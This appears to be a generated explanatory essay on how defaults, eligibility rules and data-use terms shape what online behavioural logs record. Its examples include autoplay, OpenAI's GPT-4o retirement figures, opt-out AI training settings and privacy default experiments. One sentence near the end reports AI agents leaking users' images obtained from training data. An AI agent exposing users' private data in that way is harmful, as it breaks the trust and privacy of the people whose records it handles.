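# Platform Defaults, Settings and Terms of Service as the Choice Context of Online Behavioural Logs

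## What a behavioural log records and what it leaves out

A behavioural log is a time-stamped record of what people did on an online service, such as the videos they played, the links they clicked, the products they rated and the cookie notices they accepted. A clickstream, the sequence of a visitor's clicks through a website, is one kind. Companies use these logs to calculate engagement data, which are measures of use such as watch time, likes and return visits. Companies and researchers commonly treat these data as evidence of what people want. But people took each recorded action on a particular screen and under particular rules, including the terms of service. They had some options and not others, and something would have happened by default if they had done nothing. Logs usually omit most of this choice context, which is everything about the situation of a choice other than the person.

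Psychologists have collected traces of behaviour since the 1930s, but web services made it possible to collect them from hundreds of millions of people, as *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013) points out. Logs are attractive because they record what people actually did, not what they remember or are willing to admit. But Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Google, acknowledge that a log contains a great deal about what people do and very little about why. Someone who leaves a page of search results without clicking may have found nothing useful or may have read the answer on the page, and the log would be the same in either case.

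### How an event becomes a row

Suppose someone opens a video app in the evening. The service selects some videos, puts them in an order and draws a screen. The user then acts, or does nothing for long enough that the service carries out whatever it does in the absence of an action. Tracking code in the app detects the resulting event (a play, a pause, the end of a video) and sends a message to a server, which appends a line to a table. Here is such a line, invented for the purpose:

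| User | Time | Item | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u4471 | 20:41:07 | v8820 | play | 312 s |

A row in a behavioural log might record that user u4471 played video v8820 for 312 seconds. Real rows are similar. Amazon's *Data Type Reference* lists what a video app must report to Fire TV, Amazon's television platform, while someone watches: identifiers for the content and the viewer's profile, the content's length, the current position in it and the playback state. The list has no field for how playback began. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a dataset from the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which a short-video record holds an item identifier, a timestamp, the watch duration, whether the viewer finished, and engagement such as likes and comments.

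These steps lose most of what was on the screen unless an engineer arranges to record it. *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an open-source platform for video recommendation experiments that records what the user was shown in the event itself. In the paper's example, a viewer watches a video to its end in 24.89 seconds, and the same record holds the video's position in the feed and the rules that chose the recommendations (random for the feed, similarity for the page where the video plays). The alternative is to store exposures and plays separately and match them later, but Kim and Lee object that a list of recommendations may change after a user sees it but before the user acts, so that the play is matched to the wrong list. In *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), a published industrial log, the link from an interaction to the options on screen is optional, and the value −1 marks a missing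 link.

A log of plays has no row for options that nobody took. *RecFlow* (2024), another Kuaishou dataset, does include videos that the system considered but never displayed, and it stores 0 in all their feedback fields. A 0 under "like" can therefore mean that the viewer saw the video and did not press the heart, or that the viewer was never shown it. An analyst has to check whether the video was displayed before interpreting the 0.

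### Four histories of the same row

The invented row could have come about in at least four different ways. User u4471 may have typed the title into the search box and pressed play on the result. The user may have opened the home screen, looked over twelve thumbnails and picked this video. The service may have started v8820 by autoplay after another video finished and a countdown ran, and nobody touched the remote until 312 seconds later. Or the user may have been on a free plan that unlocked only this video that day.

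The menu is the set of options open to a user at the moment of choice. On the free plan, the user could only watch one video or leave. The user at the home screen was shown twelve thumbnails but could also have scrolled down or searched, so the menu included more than the options shown. The options shown are often a better guide than the full menu to what the person compared.

A default is the outcome that follows if the user does nothing. During the countdown, the default was that v8820 would play; at the home screen, it was that the home screen would stay on display. An active choice is an outcome the user selected by an action. The free-plan play is an active choice even though only one video was available, so an active choice can still be a constrained one. A video that played by default may still have been welcome, since the viewer may have seen the title during the countdown and been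 glad to let it play.

Whether autoplay runs depends on a setting, which is a stored value that controls how the service behaves for one user and that the user can, at least formally, change. Defaults can stack, because if u4471 never changed the autoplay setting, the value the service gave it when the account was opened determined what happened at the end of every later video. That value may be stored separately from the viewing record. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) used both logs of the participants' autoplay settings and the viewing data that the participants requested from Netflix under data-protection law.

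A frame is a feature of the choice context that changes what people choose without changing which option they would prefer to end up with. The order of the thumbnails and the length of the countdown are probably frames. The free plan's lock is not a frame, because it removed the alternatives. An interface version is an identifier for the exact design a user saw, including any experimental variant. If the service was testing a five-second countdown against no countdown that evening, two users with matching rows could have seen different designs, and an analyst without the version identifier could not tell which design each user saw.

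Some logs distinguish several of these histories. JW Player's *Playback Data*, the schema for a video player that websites embed in their pages, has one field for whether a click or autoplay started the video (with "unknown" as a third value) and another for how the player's autostart was configured. *TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each watch event at the streaming service Tubi includes the part of the app it came from, such as home, search or autoplay, and the row of titles in which the viewer found it. Those fields would distinguish viewings that began with a search, on the home screen or after an autoplay countdown. The paper describes no field for the viewer's settings or the interface version.

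### What a choice reveals

Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose instead of asking them. If a person takes A when B was also available, the observer concludes that the person likes A at least as well as B. This inference requires that B was really available, and that the person would have made the same choice under a presentation that differed only in irrelevant ways, for instance with the thumbnails in a different order or with autoplay off. A label that tells the viewer something new, such as that the video contains violence, is a relevant difference, so it may change the choice without violating the second condition.

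If u4471 searched for the title, the play in this row is decent evidence that the user wanted that video more than the others they knew of. If the user picked it from the home screen, they liked the look of it more than the other thumbnails they noticed, with some allowance for its position. If the play was on the free plan, it shows that the user preferred v8820 to watching nothing on that service, but it is not evidence about the rest of the catalogue. If autoplay started the video, the play shows only that for 312 seconds the user did not think stopping it was worth the effort, assuming they were in the room.

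*The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) describes a Spotify log that records why each track started. Listeners were least likely to skip a track that started because the previous one had finished, and skipped such tracks less often than songs they had picked themselves. The paper suggests that part of the reason is that these listeners were in a "lean-back" mode, content to let the music run. It also seems likely that someone who has just heard a whole track is, on average, not skipping much at the moment. Under either explanation, an analyst who didn't know why playback began would read too much liking into the absence of a skip.

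The time people spend on a video also depends on what the platform shows around it. Kim and Lee had thirty students use their platform over four days, with the same interface and the same pool of 1,000 short videos throughout, and changed only the rule for choosing the recommendations beside a playing video. The median time on a video's page was 44.8 seconds when the recommendations came from the same category as the playing video, and 34.0 seconds when they were drawn evenly from five categories. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in satisfaction, since the two rules led students to different videos, and the sample was small. But a researcher who had only the durations could not have told that the recommendations had changed rather than the students' tastes.

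Collecting more observations doesn't remove the effect of defaults from a log. Dumais and colleagues note that noise evens out over many observations if its causes have no systematic relation to the thing under study. Defaults don't meet that condition. Autoplay pushes viewers toward more playing, so ten million rows give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of taste and autoplay.

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of AI methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. These methods commonly assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips. If a smoker is trying to quit and failing, such a method may infer that the smoker truly prefers to smoke. The problem arises at least partly because the smoker's behaviour conflicts with their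 own goal, and I doubt any extra field in a log would resolve it.

### Who relies on the inference

Recommender systems, the programs that select what a service shows each user, depend on it most directly. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) released more than 40 billion rows from the short-video service of the Russian social network VK, and describes implicit feedback such as watch time as a primary signal of preference in this field. One of the simple recommenders it tests counts more than ten seconds of watching as a positive example. *Algorithms and Architecture for Real-time Recommendations at News UK* (2017) reports the same ten-second threshold for reading on the website of *The Times*. Under such a rule, the 312-second play is a positive example whichever of the four evenings produced it. VK's rows record where the video appeared, such as the feed or search, but the public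 release gives this only as an integer, with no key.

Product teams can use logs to choose between designs by running an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to two versions of a service and compare the logged behaviour. The team knows which version each user had but can still misread the result. Dumais and colleagues mention that people may click more just because a new design gives them more things to click on. Social scientists often don't know which version each user had. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) uses the running example of measuring approval of the US president from tweets, where a character limit or a missing "dislike" button can shape what people express.

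Developers also train AI models on the logs. Salle and colleagues took Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with public weights, and trained it further on the histories of about 20 million Tubi viewers, which contain about 800 million watches. The resulting model ranks titles by how likely a viewer is to watch them next.

### Unrepresentative users and measurement error

Analysts can easily confuse missing context with other defects in a log. The people in a log chose to use the service, and they may differ from the people a researcher wants to study. Sen and colleagues call this mismatch platform coverage error. If u4471 is a student and the log contains only students, the row may accurately record what this student wanted but still be a poor guide to what pensioners want. Researchers can sometimes reduce the error by giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented on the platform,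 although how well this works depends on why people joined.

Measurement error is a gap between the recorded value and what happened. VK's watch-time field stops at 255 seconds, so the invented play would enter that dataset as 255. VK also adds up repeat viewings of the same video, so the figure may cover more than one sitting. JW Player counts a play even when the player is not visible, and its viewer identifier resets when someone clears their cookies, so one person can be counted as two. At News UK, the developers estimated reading time from the gap between clicks, which left the last article of a visit with no reading time. Labels can also mislead. "Duration" in Amazon's list is the length of the content, regardless of how much of it anyone watched.

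Context can be missing even when the user is typical and the timer is exact. If u4471 resembled the whole population and 312 were correct to the second, all four histories would still be possible. Sen and colleagues instead treat the influence of a platform's design and norms on its users' behaviour as a measurement error, which they call platform affordances error. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure a taste or an opinion and the play is only an indicator of it. But the problems have different remedies, which is a good reason to keep them separate. A better timer corrects the duration and reweighting adjusts the mix of users, but neither supplies the autoplay setting. The row needs more fields for that, such as the interface version, the options shown and the default in force. Dumais and colleagues were already advising researchers in 2013 to record the version of the system and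 what its users saw.

The simplest way to deal with restricted choices in a log is to leave out the users who faced them, but this can make the sample less representative. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) uses the listening histories of 200,000 Spotify users, all premium subscribers, whose streaming is unrestricted and free of advertising. This keeps free-plan listening out of the data, but it also excludes everyone on the free plan, whose tastes may differ from those of paying subscribers.

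## Terms of service and account rules: who may choose what

A dataset of premium Spotify subscribers can differ from a dataset of free listeners even if the two groups have identical tastes, because the two plans let people do different things. Companies set such rules in their terms of service (the contract a user accepts when opening an account), privacy policies and plan descriptions, and software enforces many of them. A rule can alter a behavioural log by determining who can select an option, which options exist, what happens when a user does nothing, or whose records the company keeps and uses.

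### Platform rules as institutions

Economists would call such a body of rules an institution. The best-known definition comes from the economic historian Douglass North, who described institutions in *Institutions* (North, 1991) as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". He included customs and codes of conduct as well as laws, and wrote that institutions, together with the usual constraints of economics, define the choice set, an economist's term for the menu. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993), he made enforcement part of the definition and compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations, such as firms, to its players.

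North was writing about bazaars, caravans and states, and his distinction between rules and players doesn't fit a platform company neatly. The company is a player in the wider economy, but it also writes and enforces the rules on its own service. Within that service, an institution is a set of enforced rules that determines what people may do and what happens if they do nothing. North thought that formal rules usually serve the people with the bargaining power to make them. This applies directly to platforms, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a platform's default is what most of its users would have chosen.

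The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) extended this kind of analysis to software in *The Law of the Horse*, which argues that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Offline, architecture is the physical world, such as a wall that nobody can see through. Online, it is code, meaning software and hardware, which people experience as conditions on their access, such as a password screen.

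Laws and norms threaten punishment after an act, while code can prevent the act. This difference affects what a log records. If a service bans spam in its terms, its log can contain the spam and the suspension that followed. If the service instead removes the "send" button from new accounts, the log will contain no messages sent from them.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) divides the rules of contract law into default rules, which the parties can change by agreement, and immutable or mandatory rules, which they cannot. Under US sales law, for example, the parties can set their own price, and a court can supply a reasonable one if the contract omits it, but they cannot agree to drop the duty of good faith.

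A setting that lets a company train AI models on a user's chats resembles a default rule in contract law, since the user can switch it off. When a company withdraws a model, the change is more like a mandatory rule, since the user cannot opt out. But legislators and courts choose the defaults in contract law. A platform is one of the parties to the contract, and it chooses both the default and how many steps a user must take to change it.

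Ayres and Gertner also argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that the better-informed party will dislike, so that this party has to reveal information to get out of it. Keeping training off until the user agrees would work this way, because the company would have to explain why anyone should turn it on. Companies sometimes impose such a default on themselves, as the AI company Anthropic did until 2025.

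### How a rule changes the recorded choice

Eligibility rules limit an option to some users, for instance by plan, age or country. If a share p of all users is eligible and a share q of those eligible users selects the option, dividing the number of selections by the number of users gives only the product p × q. When a company opens a feature to everyone after restricting it to 5% of its users, recorded use can rise twentyfold even if q stays the same. Such a rise is a platform effect, a change in recorded behaviour caused by the design of the service rather than by a change in its users.

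A company can also change everyone's options by withdrawing one or forbidding some use of it. The log then shows no new uses of the missing option and more use of those that remain. Someone who moves to a newer product because the old one is gone has shown at most that they prefer the newer product to leaving.

Rules about inaction apply to everyone who never opens a settings page. They determine which product a new account starts with and what happens to existing users when a product is discontinued. If the service moves those users to a replacement, the log will contain a lot of use of a product they never selected.

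### The retirement of GPT-4o

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is an example of all three. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, one of its older language models, from ChatGPT on February 13. It justified this partly by saying that the vast majority of usage had moved to the newer GPT-5.2, "with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". Users on the free plan had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August 2025, so this figure doesn't show that the other 99.9% preferred another model.

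GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that each consumer account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Many users complained, and a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

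On August 12 Altman wrote that GPT-4o was back in the model picker "for all paid users by default". He meant that the picker listed it without any change of settings, not that ChatGPT used it when the user picked nothing. Paid users had to turn on a setting to see some other old models, such as o3, and only Pro subscribers could select GPT-4.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) confirms that GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers.

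There was one more exception at the end. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model until April 3, 2026, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose. The rules therefore changed four times in about eight months:

| Period | Who could select GPT-4o in ChatGPT | What most users got without choosing |
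|---|---|---|
| Before August 7, 2025 | Most users | GPT-4o |
| From August 7, 2025 | Nobody whose account had GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| From August 12, 2025 | Paying users | GPT-5, later its successors |
| From February 13, 2026 | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, in custom GPTs | Newer models |
| After April 3, 2026 | Nobody | Newer models |

OpenAI's 0.1% figure comes from the third of these periods. The announcement does not give p, the share of users who were eligible at that time. If OpenAI was counting all ChatGPT users, the share of eligible users who chose GPT-4o on a given day was 0.1%/p. With an illustrative p of 5%, this is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, or 2%. It would be 1% if p were 10%, and 5% if p were 2%.

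The correct p is the share of eligible users among those OpenAI counted. If it counted people active that day, p was probably higher than the share of accounts with a subscription, since subscribers are likely to use ChatGPT more often. If "users" already meant users who could select GPT-4o, there is no need to divide.

The 2% figure is a better measure than 0.1% of how popular GPT-4o was with people who could choose it, but it does not show how many of them liked it best. Subscribers got a newer model by default and had to select GPT-4o if they wanted it. The 2% therefore leaves out anyone who mildly preferred GPT-4o but didn't bother to select it or didn't know it was still available. Before August 2025 the default had favoured GPT-4o, and Willison thinks that many people had stuck with it for that reason. So neither the heavy use of GPT-4o in July 2025 nor the light use in January 2026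 is good evidence of how many people preferred it.

The figure also measures daily use, so someone who used GPT-5.2 for work and GPT-4o every Sunday to write fiction would be counted only one day in seven. If everyone who used GPT-4o did so one day a week, and those days were spread evenly across the week, a daily figure of 2% would mean that 14% of eligible users used it each week.

It would also be a mistake to apply the 2% to free users. People who badly wanted GPT-4o had a reason to subscribe, so the rate may be higher among subscribers than it would have been among everyone else. But the figure leaves out people who had relied on the model for free and couldn't afford a subscription, however much they valued it. Altman had also promised that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model. That may have affected the number by giving devoted users a reason to select it more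 often and cautious users a reason to move their work elsewhere.

OpenAI gave reasons besides usage for retiring GPT-4o. It said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said it had then used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which supported creative work better and let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. With these improvements made, it said, retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people use. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

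These are reasonable grounds for retiring a model, and they don't depend on dividing by p. The share of all users is the right figure for estimating how many people the retirement would disrupt. Willison mentions 700 million weekly users for August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be about 700,000 people.

Users can also change a menu without selecting anything from it, as they did in August, when GPT-4o came back because subscribers complained in public. A log of model choices would contain the model's return but not the complaints that caused it. Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, made a related criticism of Lessig, that his emphasis on market choices treats social problems as a matter of separate individual decisions.

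### Whose conversations become training data

Data-use terms determine which records of users' choices a company keeps and which it can use to train a model, even when they don't change what anyone chooses. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out.

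Claude's default had changed a year earlier. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, writing for a project that archives companies' terms, explains that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if the user had enabled this. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as giving users the choice. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a selection in order to continue using Claude. (Engadget gives September 28, which was probably an earlier deadline.)

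The design of the pop-up makes it hard to treat this as a simple required choice. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training toggle that was already on. Someone who pressed "Accept" without touching the toggle actively chose to keep using Claude but allowed training by default. The stored value would be the same for someone who read the whole notice and was happy to contribute.

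GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced a similar change for its coding assistant, Copilot. From April 24, 2026, it would train on the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code of Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that opting out stops only future collection.

GitHub kept the preferences of people who had previously refused to let it collect this data for product improvements, so some of the refusals in its records predate the new policy. An analyst who wanted to know what programmers think about AI training would need the date of each refusal and the wording of the setting at that time.

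In Google's Gemini, a single setting called *Keep Activity* governed both the user's chat history and the use of chats for training. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), citing Google's help pages, reports that it was on by default for adults with personal accounts. Turning it off also disconnected Gemini from other services, which Google says include Gmail, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify. People who left it on may have disliked the training but wanted to keep their history or the connection to their email.

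In November 2026 Google began to separate its chat history and AI training settings. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that users would be able to keep their history while refusing training. Training stays on by default, so users still have to find the new control themselves, according to UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*. If more people refuse training after this change, the most likely reason is that they no longer lose their history by refusing, and the increase would not have to mean that they worry more about privacy. The update takes several weeks to reach everyone, so a before-and-after comparison would need the date on which each account received it.

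These rules produce a selected sample, so the people whose records a company can use may differ from its other users. Some groups are absent altogether. Anthropic's change did not apply to its work, government and education products, and GitHub left out Copilot Business and Enterprise. heise online's *Only with opt-out* adds that GitHub also exempted students and teachers with free Pro access. Defaults can also depend on the form of the conversation. Engadget found that Microsoft's Copilot had training on by default for ordinary conversations but off for voice, and Google's setting for Gemini audio was also off by default. Spoken requests are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the training data.

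Opting out can also turn a majority preference among users into a minority preference in the training data. Suppose 30% of a hypothetical assistant's users are wary about privacy, and that 80% of the wary users and 40% of the others would like the assistant to forget each conversation when it ends. Across all users, the share who want this is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. Now suppose that training is on by default, and that half of the wary users and 5% of the others switch it off. The remaining data covers 15% + 66.5% = 81.5% of users, and the share of them who want the assistant to forget is (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.665 × 0.4)/0.815, or about 47%.

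The error in estimating how common a preference is among all users equals the covariance between being in the data and having the preference, divided by the share of users in the data. It is zero if opting out is unrelated to the preference. But people who opt out of training probably differ from other users on questions about privacy and memory, and perhaps in how often they discuss their health or their employer.

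Opt-in data isn't necessarily more representative. If training were off by default in the same example, and 10% of the wary users and 25% of the others switched it on, the data would cover only 20.5% of users and the share would be about 46%. GitHub had previously trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, and argued that data from ordinary users would improve the model for a more diverse range of uses. This is reasonable, because a default that brings in most individual subscribers can give a broader sample than the staff of one company, but it doesn't settle whether the default is fair to the subscribers.

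Reweighting could help if the company knew which users were wary, and if the wary users who stayed resembled the ones who left. It can't correct for a group with no records, such as Copilot's business customers. Retention rules add to the problem. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, so a study of how people's requests change from year to year would draw mainly on people who had left training on.

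Later decisions can change the record of earlier behaviour. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* quotes Meta as saying that its training setting for Muse, an AI system, also applies to previous interactions. Engadget's account conflicts with this, reporting that Meta gives US users no way to opt out. Under a rule like the one Meta describes, datasets drawn in June and December could contain different users for the same week in May.

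### If almost nobody reads the terms

Most people accept terms of service without reading them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because the study analysed a behavioural log, it can't rule out that some shoppers had learned the terms elsewhere, but this is unlikely to be true of many who never opened the agreement.

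Terms can affect users who have not read them, because the company's software applies the rules. In December 2025, free ChatGPT users could not select GPT-4o, whether or not they had seen a description of the plans. Copilot subscribers who missed GitHub's announcement and did not change the setting still came under the new training policy in April.

This reply fails for rules that a company doesn't enforce. Terms of service may set a minimum age or forbid people to share an account, but if nobody checks, the rule affects only users who know about it and choose to obey. Lessig's article opens with a version of this problem. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website receives the same request from a child as from an adult. An analyst who relied on an unenforced age limit would describe the users in a log as adults when some were not. The published terms are weak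 evidence of what users could choose unless the analyst knows what the software blocked.

The reply also fails for terms that could affect behaviour only through what people believe. Google sends some Gemini chats to human reviewers and keeps those chats for up to three years. Users who don't know this will type as if nobody were reading, and may start leaving out a diagnosis or a colleague's name on the day they find out, even though the terms haven't changed. Scripps News published its instructions for opting out alongside the news that OpenAI's AI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, obtained from training data. If many users opted out after such a story, they would be reacting to what they had just learned, and the dates of the terms would not help to explain it.

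Enforcing a term does not show that a user who never read it agreed to it. Lessig observed that a shopper would notice a guard who wrote down their name and timed how long they spent in each aisle, and could decide whether to shop there. Online tracking is invisible, so the visitor has no real basis for consenting to it. Nor does a user who has never seen a training setting have a real basis for consenting to it. The user can formally refuse, but a stored value of "on" shows only that they did not change it. People leave defaults alone for several reasons, including not knowing about the setting.

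## Why defaults stick: evidence from privacy and browser settings

Researchers measure the effect of a default by asking randomly assigned groups the same question and changing only what happens to people who do nothing. If the groups' answers differ, some people who kept the default would have ended up with a different setting under another default. The size of the difference doesn't explain why they kept it, and an analyst needs to know why to judge whether a stored setting is evidence of what someone wants.

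### Consent to be contacted

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports an early and much-cited experiment on online consent. European law at the time required companies to get a person's explicit agreement before collecting personal data (opt-in), while most American websites assumed agreement until a visitor objected (opt-out). At the end of a questionnaire, the researchers asked members of an online panel for permission to contact them about further health surveys.

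In the first experiment, 277 people saw a single tick box. The label beside it was either "Notify me about more health surveys" or the same sentence with "Do NOT" in front, and the box started either empty or ticked. In the second, 235 people saw the same labels with "yes" and "no" buttons. Some started with one button already selected, while others started with neither and had to pick one to complete the questionnaire.

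| Experiment | Label | Result of doing nothing | Agreed to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tick box) | Notify me | No contact | 48.2% |
| 1 | Notify me | Contact | 73.8% |
| 1 | Do NOT notify me | No contact | 69.2% |
| 1 | Do NOT notify me | Contact | 96.3% |
| 2 (yes/no buttons) | Notify me | No contact | 59.9% |
| 2 | Notify me | None, answer required | 88.5% |
| 2 | Notify me | Contact | 89.2% |
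| 2 | Do NOT notify me | No contact | 44.2% |
| 2 | Do NOT notify me | None, answer required | 70.8% |
| 2 | Do NOT notify me | Contact | 76.9% |

In the best-known comparison, between two forms that websites commonly used, an empty box beside "Notify me" produced 48.2% consent and an empty box beside "Do NOT notify me" produced 96.3%. These forms differ in both wording and default. With the wording held constant, changing the default shifted consent by 26 to 33 percentage points in all four possible comparisons. The wording also mattered, but less consistently, since "Do NOT notify me" produced more consent than "Notify me" in the first experiment and less in the second.

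The conditions without a default are the most useful for interpreting a stored answer. With the positive wording, 11.5% of people refused when they had to answer, but 40.1% were recorded as refusing when "no" was preselected. If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly seven in ten of the refusals recorded with "no" preselected came from people who would have agreed if they had had to answer. A recorded "yes" was much better evidence of what people would have chosen, because almost the same share consented with "yes" preselected as with nothing selected.

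This asymmetry depends on what people wanted. Johnson and colleagues point out that their panel members were well disposed towards surveys. If the request were unpopular, the recorded agreements would probably be the unreliable ones. The second experiment also had only about 39 people per condition, so seven in ten is a rough figure.

A much larger repeat of the second experiment did not find the default effect. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) tested the same six conditions with 1,920 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Consent was 60.5% when the default was contact and 61.1% when it was no contact. The wording had a much larger effect, with 91.7% consenting under the positive wording and 28.9% under the negative one. Most people answered "yes" to both wordings (92% and 71%), although "yes" to the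 negative one meant refusing contact. Many may therefore have missed the word "NOT". Within the positive wording, the default moved consent by only 4.5 points.

One possible reason is that these participants earned money from surveys and had a clear interest in hearing about more of them. The same people did respond to the default, by 11 points, when asked about registering as organ donors. Chandrashekar and colleagues also write that the 2002 experiment found no effect of wording, although the original paper reports one. Their figure for the original seems to compare the two wordings only where the default was no contact, which would explain the disagreement.

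Default effects were large in at least one later experiment with more at stake. In Kormylo and Adjerid's *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, participants created a research profile and then took three surveys on sexual behaviour, romantic involvement or criminal history. Before each survey they could log in, which linked their answers to the profile, or stay anonymous. About 92% logged in when logging in was the default, 81% when there was no default and 51% when anonymity was the default. The effect didn't weaken with practice. With each further survey, log-ins rose by about two percentage points when logging in was the default and fell by about four when anonymity was.

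### Tracking permission and social accounts

The largest body of recent evidence comes from phones. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask people before tracking them for targeted advertising. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a shift from opt-out to opt-in.

Published permission rates vary widely, partly because they count different people. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reports an early figure from the analytics company Flurry, which found that 4% of mobile users in the United States and 12% worldwide allowed tracking. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* gives another company's 2022 estimate of 25%, up from 16% in May 2021. A Justice Department slide from its case against Google puts refusals at more than 80% after one year. But App Developer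 Magazine's *ATT user opt-in insights from AppsFlyer* reports that 51% of gaming-app users who see the prompt allow tracking, and IT Brief UK gives AppsFlyer's 2025 averages as just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. AppsFlyer sells advertising measurement to app companies, so it has an interest in showing that people accept tracking.

The AppsFlyer gaming figure excludes anyone who never saw a prompt. Cheyre and colleagues note that users can block all apps from asking. If an app recorded only whether it had permission, it would store the same value for users who had blocked every request, users who had seen its prompt and refused, and users it had not yet asked.

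The prompt's wording matters even when everyone has to answer. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either the prompt that Apple requires from other companies, which asks about being "tracked", or the one Apple uses for personalised advertising in its own apps. The prompt for other companies reduced agreement by 12.4 points compared with Apple's own. An analyst who compared permission rates across apps could mistake this effect of wording for greater trust in Apple.

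Meta announced in April 2025 that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had stayed within the restrictions of its Teen Accounts, which are private by default. Users of that age need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the figure reflects both the default and the permission requirement. It doesn't measure how many teenagers would have chosen a private account.

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that isolated the effect of a default. 3,500 adults were asked to sign up to a simulated social network and choose between all types of content and a feed with less sensitive content. With neither option selected in advance, 24% chose the reduced feed. With "All content types" already selected, only 15% did. Adding a description of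 sensitive content to the page, without a default, raised the share from 24% to 29%, so people's choices also depended on the information on the page.

### Designs that require a choice

Most experiments on defaults can't measure mistakes, because the researchers don't know what each participant wants. Three British trials avoided this problem by asking participants to choose settings for someone else, whose preferences they were given. The Behavioural Insights Team ran the trials with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and reported them in *Active Online Choices* (2021). Participants chose from three descriptions of a person called Alex, picking the one closest to themselves, and then adjusted a mock settings page to suit Alex. The researchers counted how many settings matched Alex's preferences.

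The existing style of page had options already selected, while the new designs made people choose. In the smartphone trial, with 1,984 participants, accuracy was 66% on the existing page and 87% with a slider that ran from less to more privacy. A single "private mode" and a design that let people delegate the settings to an outside organisation both reached about 80%. In the web browser trial, with 2,012 participants, two new designs each raised accuracy by about 35 points. In the social media trial, with 2,016 participants, none of the new designs did significantly better than the existing page, and average accuracy was a little over 70%.

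These gains don't measure the effect of removing a default on its own. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Active choices* (2021), which covers the smartphone trial, explains that each new design combined several changes to the layout, language and available options. Participants who left the old page's defaults alone would have scored 50% on average. The actual average was 66%, so many participants did change something, and the old page may also have been harder to use.

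Requiring a choice can also replace the default with a less visible one. Participants who had to delegate the choice of settings tended to pick a technology company, whose bundle suited the least privacy-conscious version of Alex. Among those acting for the most concerned Alex, accuracy was 53% when they had to delegate and 67% on the existing page, although the group was small. A log would show that the user actively chose the company, but someone else would still have selected the individual settings.

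A company also can't check its design by asking users whether they feel in control. In the social media trial, the Behavioural Insights Team found that people reported feeling more in control with new designs that had not improved their accuracy or their understanding of the consequences.

### Effort and inattention

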